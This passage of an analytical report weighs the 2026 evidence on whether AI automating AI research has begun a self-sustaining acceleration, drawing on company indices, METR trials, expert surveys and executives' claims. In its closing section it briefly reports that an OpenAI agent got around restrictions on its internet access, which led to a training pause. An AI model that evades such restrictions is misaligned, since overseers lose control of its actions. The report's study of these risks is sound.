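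Anthropic's models therefore supplied both the evidence and the ratings. A bias in the ratings would affect the 26 percent figure more than the direction of the change, unless the bias changed over time. The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. Anthropic's staff do some tasks only because Claude makes them easy, and a list drawn from records of July 2026 probably includes some of these. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its own employees have. The evaluators could check for both problems.

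Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster research had become. Suppose that the index gives shares of the time people once spent on research, and that tasks led by Claude now take them no time. If nothing else changed, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If the 64 percent of work at the "collaborates" level also took half as long, research would take 42 percent as long, making it about 2.4 times as fast. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates. Both may be too high, because supervising Claude takes time and experiments still need computers.

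### Agents that wait for people

OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), eleven days before Anthropic's index. In it, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

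By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human total. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent's time counts the same whether it is working on a good idea or a bad one.

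OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The classifier left out tasks with an unclear outcome, which may include some of the most open-ended research. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

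Some of OpenAI's less dramatic records are easier to trust. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main internal channels. Attendance also fell at the sessions where several teams helped colleagues fix experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People had no obvious reason to seek less help except that they could solve the problems more easily another way. This is good evidence that agents removed one obstacle to research, but it doesn't show how much that obstacle had slowed OpenAI down.

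Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory based Anthropic's October 2026 workforce report on company data and 17 interviews with employees. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, they found that agents' hours passed human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet waiting for human input limited the agents, taking up about 80 percent of each session.

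If the six-to-one ratio includes waiting time, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for every human hour. Setting up and supervising AI also took up more of employees' interactive sessions, rising from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

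The same report found that the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent after early 2025, although technical hiring grew overall. About a third of machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI. These hiring changes are stronger evidence than lines of code that AI was replacing some human work, because managers had to act on their judgement of AI. Managers increasingly looked for people who could work independently and make good decisions, which fits the other evidence about what Claude still did badly.

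### METR's randomised trials

Company records cannot isolate the effect of AI, because staff, computers and projects also changed between the time when people lacked good AI and the time when they had it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets to use AI.

METR's best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. They listed real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

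The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and its developers were unusually hard to help because they already knew their own code very well. Its more lasting result is that the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as without it, but they had worked only about 0.84 times as fast. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in March 2026, the fourfold gain they reported was really about 2.7-fold. That would lower the estimated gain in research productivity from about 9 to about 6 percent per point of capability, even further below the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining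 acceleration. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in both groups, but its direction is worrying.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), and both ranges include no effect.

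By then, AI had become useful enough to make the experiment unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Developers who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long they spent on any one task.

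A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, AI saves 25 percent of the total time. But if the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably higher than its estimates.

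The two trials suggest that during 2025 AI went from hindering experienced developers to helping them modestly. They cannot confirm or rule out a twofold or threefold gain in an AI laboratory in 2026, where the models were better and the staff had arranged their work around AI.

### Research that people had not published

Programming trials leave out most of what makes research difficult. RE-Bench, an older METR test, comes closer to real research by giving people and AI agents the same self-contained research tasks. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that in 2025, the best models beat people for the first two hours and then fell behind. Models have since improved a great deal, but RE-Bench's tasks have clear scores, which are much easier for agents to work towards than a vague question.

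Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks without scores in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

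Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. Claude did very well on Anthropic's supervision problem, where people had decided in advance what would count as success, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide that themselves.

In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark anticipate this weakness and argue that it may not matter much. They think great ideas are rare in AI research, and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI can already do much of this. If people only had to choose the directions, each researcher could direct far more work, so progress could speed up even if Claude never learned to choose them well.

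Their argument is plausible for improvements that laboratories can test with few resources. But extra work by agents may not help much if people make poor choices or if there are too few people to check it. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a new bottleneck, and that its staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

### Whether progress has followed

If AI had made research several times as productive, models should have started improving faster, unless something else held them back. There is much weaker evidence that the pace has changed than that people work differently. Epoch's capability index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2024 through September 2026. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks published that month, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that could be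 attributed to AI.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a similar argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI describes success on the tasks its researchers gave to agents as generally rising. Such trends are hard to interpret because researchers give better agents harder work. OpenAI partly corrects for this by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person, but two six-hour tasks can require very different amounts of judgement.

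OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code, experiments and agents. As agents take over other tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the ones that are hardest to automate. Computing power also limits progress, and the number of experiments per researcher rose partly because OpenAI had more computing power.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Demand for computing power was strong, and researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed computers, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. If the main limit on research had been a shortage of ideas or of people to run experiments, more of the computers would probably have stood idle.

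Several explanations are possible for why progress has stayed steady while the use of AI has risen. The productivity gains may be smaller than staff believe. Research may be getting harder at about the same rate as AI makes it easier. The latest agents may be too new to have affected the latest models, since Claude's "leading" share of research was under 1 percent as recently as February. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's June report did not separate AI's contribution from those of computing power, data and human research, so the report cannot be used to tell which of these explanations are correct.

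The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster programming under human direction, not a system improving itself. He is right about the difference, but faster programming can still be part of a feedback loop if the code helps produce a better model, which then writes better code. We lack evidence of how much better each model becomes as a result.

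Anthropic is more confident in its filing, where it says that internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". This doesn't contradict the system card, because if AI had raised a company's pace by 50 percent, the company could truthfully say both that AI was speeding it up and that its pace had not doubled.

### How the companies would recognise an acceleration

Anthropic and OpenAI both decided in advance what would count as a dangerous degree of automation in AI research. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, described a model that improves itself and so becomes capable of further improvements. The 2025 versions of the companies' safety policies contain more specific tests:

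| Company | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Equality with people |
| Anthropic | A year brings as much growth in effective compute as two years did on average between 2018 and 2024 | Pace of progress |
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Comparison with people |
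| OpenAI | An AI agent is better at research than human scientists | Superiority to people |
| OpenAI | AI causes an improvement as large as that from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Pace of progress |

Meeting either of the last two tests would be enough for OpenAI's "Critical" level of self-improvement. A superhuman research agent would be an early sign, and a fivefold pace a later one. OpenAI would therefore recognise an acceleration even if its agents were still worse than people at some parts of research. Anthropic also has one test based on people and another based on pace, but its newer index measures autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic intends the index to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor without human help.

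Tests based on human ability fit the view that human-level AI starts the Singularity, because they rest on the assumption that danger begins when AI can replace people. METR objects to relying on that assumption, arguing that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the objection after considering Anthropic's planned changes.

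Tests based on the pace of progress are closer to what the feedback-threshold view describes, but they don't measure feedback strength either. Extra computing power alone could double the pace, so a company also has to show that AI caused the change, as the Opus 5.5 system card tried to do. Even if AI did cause it, the doubling could be a one-time gain from adopting a much better agent, which wouldn't make further acceleration likely.

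Self-sustaining acceleration could, however, begin long before either company's test detected it. Suppose that total feedback in the model by Cunningham and colleagues rose to 1.1, just above the threshold, while algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise its growth rate by about 7 percent, so the growth rate would double after ten doublings, or about four and a half years. Finding no doubling of pace in September 2026 is therefore good evidence against a strong acceleration, but weak evidence against one that had just begun.

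### Feedback before full autonomy

AI was helping to improve AI well before it could do the whole job. In 2026, Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, ran experiments and prepared training data, while people still chose the goals. This counts against a strict trigger view, in which machines make little difference to AI research until they match human researchers. It fits the feedback-threshold view better, since a partial contribution can strengthen the feedback loop.

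A less strict version of the trigger view is still plausible, and one of Anthropic's findings supports it. Agents that spend 80 percent of their sessions waiting for people could finish those sessions five times as fast if they never had to wait. Most of the benefit would come only when people became almost or entirely unnecessary, because an agent that needs someone's decision every hour still has to wait for it. This would produce the late surge that simple models of automation predict. AI that could do all of a researcher's job would set off the surge, though computing power would still limit it.

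The same records support the process view less than they seem to. They show that a feedback loop exists, but a loop that needs more researchers and computers to keep accelerating doesn't show that a Singularity has started, even in the laboratories where AI does the most work.

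## Expert surveys and claims that the Singularity has begun

Company records don't show conclusively whether AI's help with AI research has started a larger transition, and many people who know the field have given their opinions. These opinions are weaker evidence than measurements would be. AI researchers understand the technology but have never seen an intelligence explosion, and the executives who make the boldest claims also sell AI.

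### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. They define human-level AI strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some respondents how likely an explosive rise in the pace of technology would be within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 20 and 80 percent, the same as in earlier surveys:

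| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
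| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The typical respondent thinks that explosive progress will probably follow human-level AI, but probably not within the first two years. This view is much closer to that of Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step, than to that of Vinge, who thought a month or two might be enough. Respondents also rated explosive progress within two years as twice as likely as vastly superhuman AI, so some of them may expect technology to speed up without superintelligence. However, this comparison is between different people, because each respondent received only one of the three questions about an explosion, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). About 300 people answered each question in 2023.

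Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, while their opinions about what would follow it hardly changed. They had seen language models improve enormously by 2023, but their views on the aftermath seem to rest on general arguments, which the new models did little to strengthen or weaken.

The questions also partly assume the trigger view, because they count years from the arrival of human-level AI. A researcher who expects the acceleration to begin ten years before that has no clear way to say so. One who holds the process view might answer 80 percent to the 30-year question and mean only that an acceleration already under way will continue. The medians therefore can't show that researchers think human-level AI causes explosive progress.

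The question about the argument itself starts instead from the assumption that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Respondents estimated the chance that the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years, and the median answer was about an even chance. This question is closer to the feedback-threshold view, because machines might do nearly all research before they can do every other job.

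AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents in the analysis put human-level AI at 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to compile its list of researchers.

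Small changes in wording move these dates by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, respondents to the fourth survey answered 2098. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Answers about an intelligence explosion may be just as sensitive to wording.

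Only 15 percent of those invited took part in 2023, and about 10 percent in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes a skewed sample less likely, though people with strong opinions about AI could still have been more willing to answer.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone is right about the Singularity either, since a person can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about whether AI progress will become explosive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events. On a demanding definition of human-level AI, and assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in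 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the results of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

### Researchers who think self-improvement is already here

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research about AI's current capabilities. About 22 percent said there was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 26 percent said that AI could already improve itself recursively, with less and less human involvement. Only 6 percent thought superintelligence existed.

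With only 103 respondents, either of the first two figures could easily be off by eight points. But 26 percent is 27 people and 22 percent is 23, so at least four respondents must believe that recursive self-improvement arrived before human-level AI, the opposite of the order in the trigger view.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used long interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. The researchers disagreed about when AI might automate AI research and whether an intelligence explosion was possible, but many considered such automation the field's most urgent risk. Specialists are therefore no closer to agreement on the subject than the wider field.

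### The declarations of 2026

Several heads of AI companies spoke with more confidence. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that the Singularity had arrived. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was standing in the "foothills" of the Singularity. In July, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

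These similar-sounding statements rely on different signs. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited AI systems that had broken into outside computer networks and solved open problems in mathematics. He has also said that AI is already superhuman at many things. Those claims are about what AI can do, not whether one advance in AI speeds up the next. Hassabis's metaphor puts the main climb in the future. Altman gave no test in July for whether the Singularity had begun, though his essay from the previous year had relied on feedback loops.

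Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-ins showed incompetence at isolating software during tests, not a technological tipping point. He accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but says that using tools to make better tools is as old as the flint axe. His argument is close to Hanson's 2008 argument, but Crowcroft uses it to deny that anything special has begun.

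All three executives benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued that talk of conscious machines serves to promote commercial products, and Crowcroft thinks the same of talk about the Singularity. Jensen Huang, who dismissed such talk as "made up", also has a commercial interest. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use, and might sell fewer if fear of runaway AI led governments to limit the technology.

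### Clark's test for the onset

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a probability of about 60 percent that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30 percent for 2027. He expected someone to demonstrate this with a smaller model within a year or two.

Clark draws on many tests of skills that AI research requires. In one, AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code. The best score rose from about 22 percent in September 2024 to 96 percent in December 2025. In another, AI systems further train small language models to improve their scores on various exams. By April 2026, the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for human specialists. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of the engineering in AI development,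 and perhaps all of it.

He is less sure that AI can produce original ideas, which is why he didn't choose 2027. He notes that people still cite a famous move AlphaGo played ten years earlier and that nothing more impressive has replaced it, which he considers weak evidence against machine creativity. He thinks AI could still advance itself without original ideas, but more slowly.

Clark writes that the takeoff towards automated research is happening, but he treats full automation as the decisive point, after which he finds the future nearly impossible to forecast. He therefore holds a trigger view, with AI research as the ability that matters. His view is also one of the few with a forecast that can be checked on a known date. He writes that if full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, current methods probably have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. That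 would count against his forecast, but not against the claim that full automation would set off an explosion.

### The September paper

Clark also contributed to the most prominent joint statement on the subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration in which years of AI progress take months or less. Their definition depends on the pace of progress, regardless of how machines' abilities compare with people's.

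They estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at AI research, assuming it costs about as much to run as it does today. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. They argue that extra researchers would plausibly matter, because progress would probably slow dramatically if a laboratory had a tenth as many people.

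Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put this return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At 1.2, doubling the research effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.3 times as many artificial researchers, which is more than the doubling that produced the gain. If the return stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

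Cunningham and colleagues assumed a return of 1 when they put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15 percent more research productivity per point of capability. A return of 1.2 would lower the threshold to about 12 percent, and a return of 1.9 would lower it to about 8 percent, slightly below the 9 percent they estimated AI had achieved. The three subfields may be poor guides to research on the largest models, but the comparison shows that a fairly small change in the assumed return could change the answer.

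Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether experiments need more computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. A training run can also take three months or more, which limits how soon a better model can help build the next one. There is no good evidence about which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

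They conclude that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Pachocki put his name to this conclusion about two months after Altman, the head of his company, said that we were in the Singularity. Both statements can be true only if Altman meant something looser than an explosion.

Some of the contributors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft and so have a stake in the subject, but Hinton, Bengio and most of the others work elsewhere. The paper also recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, even though this would cost the companies money and make their work less secret. For these reasons, and because it states what would count as an onset, the paper deserves more weight than the executives' declarations.

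### Whether anyone would notice

In response to the declarations, Gary Marcus said that none of the executives had defined the Singularity. He went through the likely definitions and concluded that 2026 met none of them. In his view, people did not live in an age of abundance, technological growth had not escaped human control, and "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also quotes him as doubting that later generations will ever call one moment the Singularity.

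A definition alone would not end the disagreement. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agree on how to test Altman's claim but reach different conclusions.

Nick Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to know when we cross into the Singularity. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller notices nothing special when passing the event horizon but can never return. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but also a large gap. The systems don't keep learning from their work, so he likens using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

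His comparison is a reply to people who say that life in 2026 feels too normal for a Singularity, but it isn't evidence that one has begun, since life would feel the same if it hadn't. It also concerns passing a point of no return unnoticed, which is different from self-amplification starting too slowly to notice. A laboratory could in principle measure weak feedback, but the present speed of a process doesn't show whether it is past the point of no return, because that depends on what people will still be able to do about it later.

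Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, expects people to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. Like Modis, he distrusts the impression that we are at a critical point on an exponential curve.

### If AI already matches people

The trigger view is harder to defend if human-level AI already exists. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in Nature that it does. They pointed out that no person is good at everything, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every subject. People judge one another to be generally intelligent from competent behaviour in many areas, and current language models show such behaviour in conversation, mathematics, science and programming. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. A system might lack a body, or learn differently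 from people, and still be intelligent.

Other researchers judge AI by different standards. Seth calls the Turing test a measure of human gullibility and says that true general intelligence would require a system to be good at all cognitive tasks, including common-sense reasoning. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the idea of ranking people and machines on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that AI should do as well as the best human experts, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Few people could do even one of these tasks, and Chen and his co-authors reject standards of that kind.

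If Chen and his co-authors are right that AI had reached human level by the time of the Turing test in early 2025, then under the trigger view there should have been a sharp change then or soon afterwards. Over the next year and a half, Epoch's index stayed on its earlier trend. Work inside AI companies changed a great deal during that time, but the world economy changed very little.

A defender of the trigger view could say that the change is late. An eighteen-month delay fits Chalmers's timing, but it is a serious problem for anyone who accepts both Vinge's timing and the argument in Nature.

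The better answer is the one defenders give about chess, that AI has matched people in a way that doesn't close the feedback loop. A system can hold a conversation and pass difficult exams without being able to run a research programme. This answer makes the ability to improve AI the trigger, rather than human-level intelligence as such.

Someone could instead reject the argument in Nature and insist that human-level AI must match people at everything. Uneventful years before that happens would then not count against the trigger view, but the view would require that machines far better than people at most research tasks make little difference before that point.

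### The Riemann proof and the claims of November

The contrast between narrow and general ability became much sharper in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. In August, Anthropic did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof.

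Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, which has about 17 million lines. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had also run the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other checks by professional mathematicians. Some news reports continued to call the result unverified. It was still unsettled in one sense, because no person yet fully understood the proof and the institute that offers a $1 million prize for a solution had not decided what to do.

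In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems of this kind by 2050. If this result counts despite a mathematician's part in the proof, their forecast was more than two decades too late. Alpöge chose the promising approach, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought their exchanges showed AI working "more like a tool", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

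Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the Singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he named no model and gave no further evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is not intellectual work, so LeCun's example doesn't refute superintelligence in the usual sense, but it does show that AI had not matched people at everything. One proof, however great, is also far from enough to establish superintelligence.

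Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, argued from the proof that AI should soon be able to automate its own development, because he considers AI research much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes his view that the remaining gaps between AI and vastly superhuman performance in every field "are no longer intelligence" but specialised know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation".

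Wang's premise may be right, but it weakens the simple view that human-level AI triggers the Singularity. If intelligence is no longer the obstacle and progress still depends on experiments and practical knowledge, more intelligence won't by itself set off an explosion. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. AI research often lacks such a check, and Claude has done worst on research tasks where people had not defined success in advance.

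The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) had made a similar objection to predictions based on an earlier wave of AI proofs, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He accepts that many of the proofs are correct but denies that they show an ability to invent new theories or to sustain self-improvement without people. He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to keep one another going. Similarly, AI systems that improve particular programs under human direction are a long way from a process that sustains itself. His argument is strong against a fully autonomous loop, but it matters less to the feedback-threshold view, which allows people to remain part of the loop.

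Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues that AI now produces new knowledge, some of which helps to build better AI. His most relevant example is a proof about matrix multiplication, an operation AI relies on heavily. OpenAI released the proof in October. Doubling the width of very large matrices multiplied the work by about 5.2 under the old record, and multiplies it by about 4.8 under the new one. Other mathematicians have since written up and extended the proof.

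The proof probably has no effect on the next model, because the methods behind such records have so far been useful only for matrices far larger than any computer handles. It would be a striking case of self-improvement if it made AI cheaper to run. Other results that Bauschard lists are still uncertain. For instance, no outside expert had checked any of the six papers that a Google system produced in a single day. The November results are very good evidence that AI can surpass people in one of the fields where people have worked hardest, but they are almost no help in estimating how fast AI improves AI.

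### Under way or unstoppable

Even if the Singularity has begun, it may still be possible to stop it. Events in 2026 showed that AI companies could still interrupt their work. Yet people who say that the Singularity has begun often also mean that it is too late to stop it, as Altman's and Musk's talk of an event horizon suggests.

In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused further training and most other work with its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

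These pauses are compatible with AI progress that sustains its own acceleration. Such progress can speed up without more computers, but it stops if people switch off the existing ones.

The pauses also don't show that anyone could stop AI development as a whole. They were short, and each covered one company while its competitors carried on. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling. But the evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own, and they would make progress easier to monitor without slowing it.

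Amodei's position assumes that a company that slows down alone will mostly hand the lead to others. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate this difficulty and could simply stop. Wang, too, wrote in November that the path to superintelligence "is not inevitable". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. In Burtsev's basic model, this shift would slow the acceleration without changing whether each gain leads to a larger one, so progress could speed up again as soon as a laboratory moved its computing power back to improving AI.
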